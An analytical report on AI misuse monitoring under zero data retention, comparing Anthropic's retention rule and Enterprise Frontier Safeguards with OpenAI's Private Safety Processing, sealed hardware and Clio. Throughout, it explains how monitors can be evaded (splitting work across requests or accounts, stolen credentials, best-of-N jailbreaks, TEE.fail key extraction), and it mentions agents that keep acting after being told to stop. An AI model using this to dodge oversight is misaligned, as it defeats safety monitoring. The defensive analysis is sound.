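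### How far unseen conversations can change the total

Suppose that 40% of a provider's conversations come under ZDR, and that it finds a certain harm in 0.15% of the conversations it can see. If *h* is the unknown rate in the rest, then:

overall rate = 0.6 × 0.15% + 0.4 × *h* = 0.09% + 0.4*h*

The overall rate could be anywhere from 0.09%, if none of the unseen conversations are harmful, to 40.09%, if all of them are. The higher figure is implausible, but nothing in the visible conversations rules it out. Collecting more visible conversations would only make the 0.15% rate among them more precise. The range would stay 40 percentage points wide because the provider cannot see 40% of conversations.

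To narrow the range, the provider has to assume something about *h*.

| Assumption about the unseen conversations | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09% to 40.09% |
| Harm is at most ten times as common, or a tenth as common, as in the rest | 0.096% to 0.69% |
| Harm is at most three times as common, or a third as common | 0.11% to 0.27% |
| Harm is exactly as common | 0.15% |

The last assumption is the most convenient and probably the hardest to defend. ZDR customers are businesses that wanted secrecy and passed an approval process, so there is little reason to expect them to resemble other customers. For emotional dependence, a provider could reasonably assume that harm is no more common among them, since lonely people rarely use something like a bank's programming agents. That would put the overall rate between 0.09% and 0.15%. But the provider would need to check that none of its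 ZDR customers runs a companion app or a counselling service.

The same assumption would be rash for cyber misuse. Attackers have good reason to prefer accounts whose conversations nobody can review. The approval process should keep many of them out, but they can steal an approved customer's credentials, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some have done so. If a provider watches ZDR traffic less closely because it trusts the customers, those customers' credentials become more useful to attackers.

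Classifier scores can fill part of the gap, because a provider can compute them for ZDR conversations too. But to estimate the rate of harm from the number of flags, the provider needs to know how often the classifier is wrong on that kind of traffic. At the same threshold, Reflection AI's probe wrongly flagged 0.56% of the harmless coding sessions and 6.9% of harmless transcripts from deployed systems. Both error rates are more than three times the 0.15% the provider is trying to measure.

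A better way to narrow the range is to check a random sample of the unseen conversations. Suppose ZDR customers' own staff examined 3,000 of them, drawn from all such customers, and found no harm. The provider could then be about 95% confident that *h* is below 0.1%, and that the overall rate is below 0.13%. The staff would have to recognise the harm and be willing to report it. If only the more careful customers took part, the provider would learn little about the others.

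Unseen traffic can also produce a false trend. Suppose a provider can initially see all conversations, 60% from consumers and 40% from businesses, and harm appears in 0.15% of the consumer conversations and 0.02% of the business ones. The overall rate is 0.098%. If all the businesses then move to ZDR, the visible rate rises to 0.15%, even though nobody's behavior has changed. The provider can avoid this mistake by comparing only groups it could see in both periods.

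### The rule of 9 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for all prompts to and outputs from both models, on every platform that offered them. For customers who used the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the data stayed in the cloud company's own environment. Consumers were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their chats. Businesses with ZDR agreements could keep ZDR for older models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrode those agreements for traffic to the new models, with no opt-out.

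Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of versions of the same prompt until the model answers one. Other examples are state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. Anthropic also expected the stored data to help it "identify and reduce false positives", according to the announcement quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. This is plausible because a reviewer can clear an honest customer by reading the flagged conversation.

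These threats do not all justify the same amount of storage. Hundreds of variations on a prompt can arrive within an hour, and counting each account's blocked requests might reveal them even if no text is stored. The argument for keeping text is much stronger for an espionage campaign, which can last for weeks and consist of requests that look like routine IT work.

By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could gain access in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and Anthropic recorded each instance in a log that the reviewers could not alter. The company deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it, and promised not to train new models on it. These measures protect customers quite well from curious employees, but they would not prevent a court from ordering Anthropic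 to hand over stored conversations.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that requiring 30 days of storage would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. It still called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Companies rarely volunteer that a policy may hurt their sales, so this is some reason to think that Anthropic believed such attacks were a real danger, though it is not evidence of how large the danger was.

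### Customers object

Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its legal and compliance teams reviewed how Anthropic would handle the data, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. It still offered the model to customers through GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Foundry, according to The Free Press Journal. That newspaper and the Reuters story in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* both relied on a report in The Verge, so they are not independent sources. The restriction during the review does not mean that Microsoft found the retention rule unlawful. Microsoft could keep its own secrets from Anthropic and let customers decide about theirs without contradicting itself.

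According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI models reason, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have meant exposing its private questions. Programmers had a similar worry about their code. In lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, the commenter pseudosavant pointed out that a programming agent's traffic can amount to the entire codebase someone works on.

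The GDPR allows storage that is necessary for a legitimate purpose, so Willing (2026) is too sweeping in saying, in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, that storing proprietary data breaches the GDPR and other privacy rules. Willing gives this as the reason banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more accurately describes such storage as awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

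Anthropic says business customers told it that letting another company hold their data would require them to notify all their own customers and update their contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, and want any reviewer to be one of their own trained staff. A 30-day limit does not solve either problem, because both arise on the first day of storage.

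The security chiefs of two customers, Databricks and Stripe, praised the rule in statements on Anthropic's help page, which is reproduced in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. But by September, Stripe had welcomed the chance to keep its logs in its own cloud storage. Databricks was among the companies testing OpenAI's alternative, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. Both companies may have wanted the monitoring all along without wanting Anthropic to hold the text.

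In August, while previewing a rival product, OpenAI argued that mandatory storage conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and their commitments to the people they serve. The product, Private Safety Processing, analyses related conversations without letting OpenAI staff read them. The Next Web reported that The Wall Street Journal interpreted the preview as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers. OpenAI still agreed that some serious risks appear only across several conversations. Denying this would have made ZDR easier to sell, so OpenAI's agreement is stronger evidence for Anthropic's diagnosis than Anthropic's own statements.

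The most persuasive objection concerns the exceptions to the 30-day period. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that Anthropic decides what to flag without disclosing its criteria, and that a flag can extend storage to two years and let reviewers read the content. A law firm defending an accused hacker, for example, cannot predict whether its work will be flagged. Publishing the exact criteria would help attackers avoid being flagged, but Anthropic could publish the categories and how many business conversations it flags in each.

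Forrester raised the possibility of government access, noting that the 30-day period matches one in a White House executive order. That order set up a voluntary framework for companies to share models with the government before release. It does not concern customers' conversations, so the match is weak evidence of a connection.

### The retreat of 1 September

On 20 August, Reuters reported that Anthropic would still require 30 days of storage but let business customers keep the data on their own cloud infrastructure. Anthropic announced this system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic said that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had "found it difficult to use models with data retention".

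Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers the temporary exemption only for the Fable models, which now include Fable 5.2, and only for eligible customers' internal business applications. Willing's headline, that Anthropic had dropped the requirement for Mythos, therefore overstates the change. Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption, and its real-time classifiers still run. AWS says the exemption lasts until 31 December 2026 on Amazon's cloud. The 30-day rule remains the default for other business customers, though *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprises can now keep the stored prompts and responses on their own servers.

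Anthropic restored ZDR before the replacement was ready, temporarily giving up the ability to examine activity across conversations, which it had called essential in August. It may have decided that large, well-known businesses pose little risk, or that losing their business would cost too much. The first explanation fits poorly with its announcement, which cites the theft of enterprise customers' credentials as a reason to monitor traffic over time. The announcement does not include the number of attacks that the real-time classifiers missed but the stored conversations revealed, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection Anthropic gave up.

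## Detecting misuse in content the developer cannot read

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a system meant to restore the detection of misuse across sessions while customers store their own chats. The provider's software reads the chats, but its employees do not. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it", because software has to decrypt a chat to scan it. Customers therefore still have to trust the provider's software.

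### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026 and promised a rollout and a technical paper in September. The phased rollout began on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's implementation guide by the consultancy Convective. OpenAI has also published the paper and now refers customers to one of its appendices.

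A customer that wants ZDR with PSP first sets up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account. OpenAI's classifiers still score each request as it runs. If a classifier flags an exchange for closer review, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and each record's location, but no copy of the text.

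OpenAI's automated systems then examine related exchanges together, looking for people who repeatedly probe the safeguards and for AI agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI learns only its category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff still can't read the content.

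A customer that disputes a decision can investigate in its own systems and choose to send OpenAI the relevant text, but proving its innocence this way means giving up some privacy. A law firm representing an accused hacker might have a good explanation that it isn't free to share.

According to Convective, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record if the customer turns on customer-managed keys. A customer that leaves this setting off presumably relies more on the access controls of its storage account.

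Storing only selected exchanges reduces what a thief or a court could obtain, but it also limits detection. Suppose an attacker splits a job into 20 requests, a classifier refers none of them, and the sampling policy picks 5% of requests at random. The software would need at least two of the 20 to notice a connection, but the chance that two or more reach the store is only 26%, and the chance that none do is 36%. Sampling whole accounts would work better for this purpose, because the software would have all 20 requests in 5% of cases, though it would have nothing in the other 95%.

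OpenAI also has a version that stores content on its own servers, called Private Retention with PSP and formerly "Eyes Off". It reserves the right to move particular customers to this version for particular models after telling them in writing. It does not need to suspect a severe risk to do this, as it does to withdraw ZDR and let staff read flagged chats (see the previous section). OpenAI excludes the stored content from human review "unless required by applicable law". In August, it described an option in which customers controlled the keys and OpenAI's staff had no copy. The legal exception suggests that someone at OpenAI could still access the text in some cases, so a customer should ask whether the August description applies to the version it has been given.

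PSP covers businesses only. The Next Web noted that data settings for ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro users stay as they are.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic says it designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the company opened a public beta in November. Eligible customers can now use the Fable and Mythos models with EFS. Other business customers must generally still let Anthropic or its cloud partners store their data for 30 days.

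As with PSP, Anthropic's classifiers check each request as it arrives. The prompts and outputs then go to storage in the customer's own cloud account, in a form Anthropic calls Sealed Safety Data. Automated systems repeatedly analyse a rolling window of this traffic, updated daily. In August, before the launch, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reported that EFS customers would also have to keep 30 days of data.

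The systems look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. Anthropic's September threat report shows why they have to monitor across sessions. It described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent assigned attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitor that retained nothing between sessions might have detected the use of those credentials but not where they came from.

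When the software detects a possible threat, it creates a record called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or outputs. The customer's security team can retrieve the record from the company's storage or through an API, add it to the software they already use to track security alerts, and investigate. Anthropic says its own employees don't need to review the case, which addresses one of customers' objections to the 30-day rule.

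The customer has to choose customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately, so a company could use EFS and still allow Anthropic's staff to review its chats. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company to store, read and move the data. Under EFS's version of ZDR, Anthropic does not accept batches of requests or run the agents it normally hosts. Using a customer-managed key turns off structured outputs, which force answers into a fixed format, on the Fable and Mythos models.

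When the beta launched, customers could use EFS through Anthropic's own platform, Anthropic's platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Pogorelec reported that support for Microsoft Foundry was coming soon. Anthropic doesn't monitor all Claude traffic itself, because on Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment.

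Before signing, customers should check whether Anthropic can keep flagged chats under EFS. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies of the data after transferring it to the customer, and that their staff cannot review it. Yet in its general documentation, Anthropic still reserves the right to keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years "even with ZDR". Anthropic now calls its older arrangement "Legacy ZDR", and it is unclear from the clause whether it applies only to that arrangement. If it also covers EFS, Anthropic could keep the chats a customer would most want private for longer than any others.

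### How the two systems differ

| | Private Safety Processing (ZDR version) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (all options on) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | Customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | Customer's Amazon or Google storage, with Microsoft planned |
| What is stored | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a policy samples | Traffic in a rolling window |
| Who controls the keys | OpenAI's key cannot decrypt alone if customer keys are on | Customer |
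| Who sees an alert | Customer in full, OpenAI in outline | Customer |
| Who investigates | Customer, which may share content with OpenAI | Customer |
| What the provider learns about a threat | Category and severity | Anthropic's announcement mentions alerts to the customer only |

EFS should give the software more evidence because it doesn't need an earlier classifier to flag content before storing it. AWS makes the same distinction for ordinary customers who use the two companies' models on Bedrock. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, but all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1. PSP, on the other hand, guarantees that someone other than the customer is told about a serious alert.

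Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, compared PSP with Anthropic's 30-day rule in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI, at least on paper, because the customer now holds both the case and the alert.

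### What the provider can no longer find out

Neither system is well suited to detecting an attacker who works through several customers' accounts. Suppose someone steals credentials from three banks and sends a third of a job through each. Each bank's store contains only its own third, so the job is as hard for the software to detect as it was with the three unconnected accounts described earlier. The attacker could also use Claude through Bedrock one day and Google the next. AWS does not share the stored text with the companies that make the models, so Anthropic could not combine the two halves.

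OpenAI can at least count its alerts across customers, though this may not help much. Suppose 500 customers each produce a false cyber alert once every five weeks on average. OpenAI would expect 100 false alerts a week, give or take 10 by chance. A campaign that set off one alert at each of ten customers in one week would raise the expected total to 110, which is within the normal variation.

A more specific alert category would make misuse easier to spot. If OpenAI expected only two false alerts a week for attempts to copy files from one particular kind of backup server, twelve would stand out. But OpenAI would also learn something about what a customer runs or has been asking about. More precise alerts are easier to connect with one another, but they also reveal more of the conversation. A provider could instead compare metadata such as IP addresses, which it may already have, but that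 works only if the attacker is careless about hiding them.

A misuse notice can backfire when the customer is the attacker. The dating-app studio described earlier presumably already knew that its personas were deceiving people. Under EFS, the notice would go to the studio's own security team, if it had one, and would show the studio which behaviour to change. PSP is better here because OpenAI also gets the category and severity and can suspend the account. A dishonest customer might try to empty its storage or switch off its keys, and the provider could respond to missing records by stopping service. But the customer could avoid this by leaving the records alone and sending its worst requests through someone else's account.

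Anthropic can limit this risk by choosing who is eligible, and its real-time classifiers can still block a request whatever the customer does with its alerts. These protections are reasonable if EFS customers are mostly large banks and hospitals, but they would be much weaker if Anthropic opened the system to any small company that could pay. Even at a bank, the employee who receives the alerts may be the one misusing the system.

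False alarms are also harder to correct. Suppose OpenAI sends out 1,000 alerts and customers appeal 200 of them with the text attached. If 180 of those turn out to be false, the overall share of false alarms could be anywhere from 18%, if the other 800 alerts were all right, to 98%, if they were all wrong. OpenAI cannot assume that the 200 resemble the rest, because customers choose which alerts to appeal. They will send in the embarrassing mistakes, but probably not the alerts that led them to dismiss an employee.

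Anthropic is also not allowed to use the stored conversations to train its models or classifiers. This protects customers, but a detection mistake in one customer's stored conversations doesn't improve detection for the next customer unless the first one reports it. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers can find such mistakes themselves. The providers could recover some of this feedback by asking customers to mark each alert true or false. They could also place test attacks in the traffic of willing customers and count how many the software catches, since the correct answer for each test is known in advance.

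Customers may also struggle to check alerts. OpenAI expects them to investigate using information in their own systems, but a company that chose ZDR because it wanted no logs might have little to check a warning of a severe cyber threat against. Gogia warns that PSP does not replace a company's own forensic record, and that zero retention only moves the burden of investigation.

Neither system is much use for studying slow changes in how people use AI. The chats expire after about a month and are spread across many separate accounts, and the alerts cover serious misuse rather than changes such as hospital staff no longer checking the model's answers. The provider's software could in principle count signs of such changes before the text expired, but the customers agreed to a search for attackers, so the provider would need a new agreement to look for anything else. PSP's store would also give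 misleading rates unless the software separated the sampled exchanges from those a classifier had flagged as suspicious.

### Who is responsible for software that reads a customer's files

Munish Kumar Sharma, whom Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* identifies as Wells Fargo's security chief, helped design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The bank says, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," but the legal responsibilities are less clearly divided.

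The processor under the GDPR depends on where the customer runs the model. Anthropic names itself as the processor on its own platform, on AWS's version of that platform, on the version of Google Cloud that Anthropic manages and on Microsoft Foundry. It names the cloud company on Bedrock and on the version that Google manages. A customer that runs the same model in two places may therefore need two contracts, and a different company may have scanned the chats in each place.

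The processor label fits EFS fairly well, because the software looks for threats to the customer and reports to the customer. It fits PSP less well, because OpenAI uses the alert to decide whether somebody has broken OpenAI's rules. That is OpenAI's own purpose, so OpenAI is arguably a controller for that part and would need its own legal ground. OpenAI could not easily avoid this by pointing out that it sees only a category and a severity. If the account belongs to one person, "cyber threat, high" is rather damaging personal data about that person.

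The customer now also has to secure the store, tell its users about the scanning and answer their requests for deletion. OpenAI forbids customers to delete the records early, but the GDPR normally gives a controller up to a month to respond to a request, and a 30-day record will usually have expired by then. A customer can't rely on expiry if it is supposed to act without undue delay, so a way to remove one user's records sooner would be safer.

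An alert can also make the customer easier to blame if something goes wrong. Suppose a hospital receives a Safety Case about stolen credentials, nobody opens it for two weeks, and the thief takes patients' records. The patients could argue that the hospital had been warned, and Anthropic could respond that it had delivered the warning and had no right to read further. This division of responsibility is sensible if the hospital has a security team on duty, but for a clinic with one part-time technician it may only shift the blame to the clinic. On Bedrock, AWS emails questions about suspected abuse to the address on the customer's account and may suspend a customer that doesn't respond, so someone needs to be checking that inbox too.

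Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party demand documents in its opponent's "possession, custody, or control". A publisher suing OpenAI could argue that OpenAI controls records which its software writes, indexes and reads, wherever they are stored. OpenAI could reply that it cannot extract the text without the customer's key. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted in August that neither company had addressed this question. Even if OpenAI won the argument, the publisher could subpoena the customer. A customer with PSP or EFS may have a month of chats to hand over, while one with true zero retention would have none.

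### Hardware that keeps its operator out

Customers of both systems must trust that the software does only what the provider claims. Customer-managed keys provide a partial check. The customer creates the key in its own cloud account, and every operation the provider performs with it appears in the customer's audit log, according to Anthropic. The customer can see when someone used the key, but not what the program did with the chat after decrypting it.

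A trusted execution environment can answer part of that second question. It is a sealed section of a processor that runs approved code on data its operator cannot read. The memory is encrypted, and the rest of the machine, including the administrator's account, has no access to it. To show a distant user that the right code is inside, the processor uses remote attestation, which works roughly like this:

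1. When the sealed section starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
2. It signs the hash, together with a new public key for this session, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the hash with a public list of approved versions.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts the chat with the session key, so that only the sealed section can open it.

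If the operator changes one line of the code, the hash changes and the phone sends nothing. With an ordinary privacy policy, a user can't tell from outside whether the company has changed its software.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for AI requests too large for a phone, applies this idea on servers with Apple's own chips. The servers are meant to delete each request after answering it. Apple gave its engineers no way to log in remotely, even during a breakdown, and only logs and metrics it specified in advance can leave a server. Requests pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's IP address. Apple publishes the software for each version so that researchers can inspect it, and has offered rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

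This design allows Apple to count errors and measure load, but rules out most of the detection described so far. The model can still refuse a dangerous request, and a classifier could run beside it in the sealed section. But Apple has deliberately made it hard to connect two requests from the same person, so nobody can notice that a user is moving towards building a weapon or having a breakdown. Apple can accept this more easily than OpenAI can, as long as people mainly use the service to rewrite emails and summarise notifications.

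WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta announced in 2025, does something similar for people who want AI to summarise their unread messages or suggest a reply. WhatsApp encrypts messages between phones so that Meta cannot read them, but sending them to an ordinary AI server would have let Meta read them. The phone therefore sends them to attested hardware through an outside relay, with an anonymous credential proving that the sender is a WhatsApp user without revealing which one. Meta allows only approved kinds of log lines, such as error messages, to leave the hardware. The credential lets Meta block people who are not WhatsApp users and limit traffic, but not ban the author of a particular request. The privacy of other people in the chat also depends on the hardware, because it processes their messages even if they never asked for a summary.

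Confer, launched in December 2025 by Moxie Marlinspike, a co-founder of the encrypted messenger Signal, is closer to a normal chatbot in that it keeps a user's chat history. It encrypts that history with keys that come from the user's devices, and runs the model in a trusted execution environment. The operator can see that an account exists and roughly how much it is used, but it cannot read a month of chats to find out whether someone is being drawn into a delusion, and it has no readable chats to give a court. Software on the user's device could still check the saved history for signs of a developing delusion and warn the user, which may be the most useful form of monitoring that this design permits.

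Users of all three services still have to trust that the chip maker has protected the secret signing key, that the app performs the check honestly, and that somebody competent has read the published code, because a hash only identifies the program that is running and does not show that it is harmless. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for under $1,000, placed it between a server's memory and its motherboard, and extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems. With such a key, someone could make an unsealed machine pass as a sealed one. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most criminals lack but the company that owns the data centre has. The researchers did not target Apple's own chips.

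### Could a sealed classifier watch for misuse?

A provider could also run the monitoring software inside sealed hardware. The software would read a month of chats and send out an alert with a category and a severity, but it would have no way to release anything else. Customers could verify this restriction instead of taking it on trust. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption, sealed hardware and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

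Attestation works best with software that rarely changes, but the provider will want to update its classifier quickly whenever attackers find a new way to evade it. Each new version has a new hash, and somebody outside the company should inspect it before users accept it. Publishing the classifier would make inspection easy, but attackers could then practise on their own copy until they found a way past it. The provider could instead show it to a few independent auditors and publish only the hash, but users would then have to trust the auditors.

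An auditor can read ordinary code and confirm that it sends out only a category. But a classifier is mostly a large collection of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether it flags union organisers as well as malware. The auditor has to test it on many examples and may miss something. Restricting each alert to one of eight categories helps, because the program then reveals at most three bits of information each time and could not leak a whole conversation. It could still flag the people the operator wanted to find.

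During an incident, the provider may want to read a particular chat, for example to find out which hospital an attacker is about to hit. If the hardware lets an employee do this in an emergency, users have to trust the company's definition of an emergency. If it doesn't, the provider may know that something terrible is being planned but have no details to pass on. OpenAI plans to allow such access for consumer chats. It says it is developing features to keep consumers' data private even from its employees, but that automated systems will still look for serious misuse and may send the most critical cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a human reviewer. ChatGPT would become more private, but the company could still read some chats, which Confer's design prevents.

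## Producing usage statistics without people reading the chats

Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are meant to detect attackers. To notice gradual changes, such as a model beginning to flatter its users, a provider needs statistics on a very large number of chats. Having people read the chats would be intrusive and slow, since a person reading 200 a day would need 5,000 days to read a million.

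Anthropic and OpenAI have language models read the chats, and researchers see only counts and short descriptions. Anthropic's tool, Clio (renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026), forms its own groups of similar chats. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT used categories the researchers had set in advance.

### How Clio turns chats into groups

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system in enough detail for another provider to copy most of it. Suppose a provider runs it on 100,000 chats, including the four below. The chats and all the numbers about them are invented.

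| What the user wrote | Summary |
|---|---|
| "I'm Marta, I clean rooms at a hotel in Kassel. Dr Weber put me on blood-pressure pills on Monday and now I'm dizzy. Can I take half?" | The user asked whether to halve the dose of a new blood-pressure medicine because of dizziness. |
| "Dad's legs ache since he started statins and the surgery in Leeds won't pick up the phone." | The user asked whether a relative's new cholesterol medicine could cause leg pain. |
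| "Write a toast for my sister Ana's wedding in Porto." | The user asked for a wedding toast for a sibling. |
| "There are nine of us on the drug trial in Ghent. Is the rash normal?" | The user asked whether a rash was a normal side effect of an experimental treatment. |

The summaries come from the first stage, which extracts attributes of each chat. Anthropic calls these facets. Ordinary software can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, a small model reads the chat and answers a question about it, for example what the user wanted overall. Its instructions limit the answer to two sentences and forbid names, places and other proper nouns. Marta's summary therefore mentions the dizziness but not her name, Dr Weber or Kassel.

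Another model then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The questions about blood pressure and statins share few words, but their embeddings should be close together and far from the wedding toast's.

An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into *k* groups, or clusters. It looks for the *k* centres that make this total as small as possible:

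total = Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*(*i*)‖²

Here *x*ᵢ is the embedding of summary *i*, *μ*(*i*) is the centre nearest to it, and the bars stand for the distance between them. The algorithm starts with guesses for the centres and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

With two numbers per summary instead of 768, the dizziness question might be at (0.9, 0.2), the leg pain at (0.8, 0.3) and the toast at (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the centres start at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distance from the dizziness question is 0.05 to the first centre and 1.45 to the second, so it goes in the first group. The leg pain also goes in the first group, and the toast goes in the second. The first centre then moves to (0.85, 0.25), halfway between the two medical questions.

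In practice, *k* can be many thousands. Anthropic does not publish the values of *k* it uses, because they could help an attacker work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

Next, a larger model writes a two-sentence description of each cluster and a name of at most ten words. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside it, so that the description and name reflect what sets the cluster apart. Marta's cluster might be called "Ask about side effects of newly prescribed medicines" and contain 312 chats from 290 accounts.

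Thousands of cluster names are too many to read through, so the last stage arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. A model proposes broader headings, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best heading and renames the headings to fit what they now contain. It repeats this for each level, and the number of headings shrinks by about the same factor each time. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 headings at the top and three levels in all, the factor is (10 / 1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 headings. The medicine cluster might sit under "Get advice on symptoms and treatments", which sits under "Answer health questions". An analyst can click through these headings and see, for instance, which languages people used, but cannot open Marta's chat.

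### The four privacy layers

The first layer of protection is the instruction to leave private details out of the summaries, but it isn't enough for the patient in Ghent. Even with the city omitted, someone who knows about the trial might still guess who was asking if the treatment is unusual.

As a second layer, Clio drops any cluster with too few chats or too few accounts. If the rash question ends up in a cluster of 40 chats from 3 accounts, and the provider requires at least 30 accounts, Clio drops the cluster. A minimum number of chats alone might not have excluded it, since a worried patient can easily start a dozen chats about the same rash.

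In the third layer, the model that describes the clusters is also instructed to leave out private information. This matters if the first model has included the same private detail in several summaries.

Finally, a model audits each description on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify one person or a few people, and a 2 means it could identify a particular company, school or community. Text that narrows the field to a few thousand people gets a 3, which Anthropic considers acceptable. If 60 workers at one ceramics factory had asked about dust in their lungs, their cluster might pass the size limit, but the audit should remove the cluster if its description names the factory. The audit assesses only how identifiable the people or groups are. One example in its instructions gives the best score, 5, to a description of someone's severe suicidal thoughts, because nothing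 in it points to a particular person.

None of these layers gives a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy would provide one by limiting how much any one user's data can change the published result. Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply to free-text descriptions, so they relied on tests instead.

### What the 2024 tests found

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio grouped the chats into small clusters, then sorted the clusters into the 20 topics. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Because the researchers supplied the topics, this result shows that Clio seldom gets a chat's subject wrong, but it is weaker evidence that Clio would produce sensible topics unaided. The researchers also ran it without the list and found most of its groups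 reasonable.

Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which probably worsened both the artificial chats and the analysis. Some of the harmful topics also overlapped.

Staff checked 200 real chats by hand and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The typical mistake was to leave out some requests in a long chat that covered several subjects. Staff also found that about 3% of the chats in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

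The researchers used an automated auditor to check 5,000 real conversations for private information. It found some in about 10% of the raw chats, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions. The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details. But Claude models both wrote and audited the descriptions, so they could miss the same kinds of private information, a risk that Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Outside experts have since attacked Clio's published results to look for such failures.

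The researchers estimated that analysing 100,000 chats would cost $48.81, including $45 to read and summarise them. As calculated earlier, an imperfect classifier might need 740,000 chats to detect a small change. Analysing that many would cost about $360, which few providers could plausibly say they can't afford.

### Spam networks, launches and faulty classifiers

Anthropic's safety team has used Clio to find coordinated misuse. In one cluster, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single chat broke the rules, because asking for keywords is normal, but investigators found that the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company identified the network in late September 2024 and then removed it. Clio also led investigators to accounts that used one elaborate prompt to get sexual role-play,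 and to others that resold access to Claude. Several of these groups varied their wording enough to get past software that looks for matching text, but Clio still grouped their requests by meaning.

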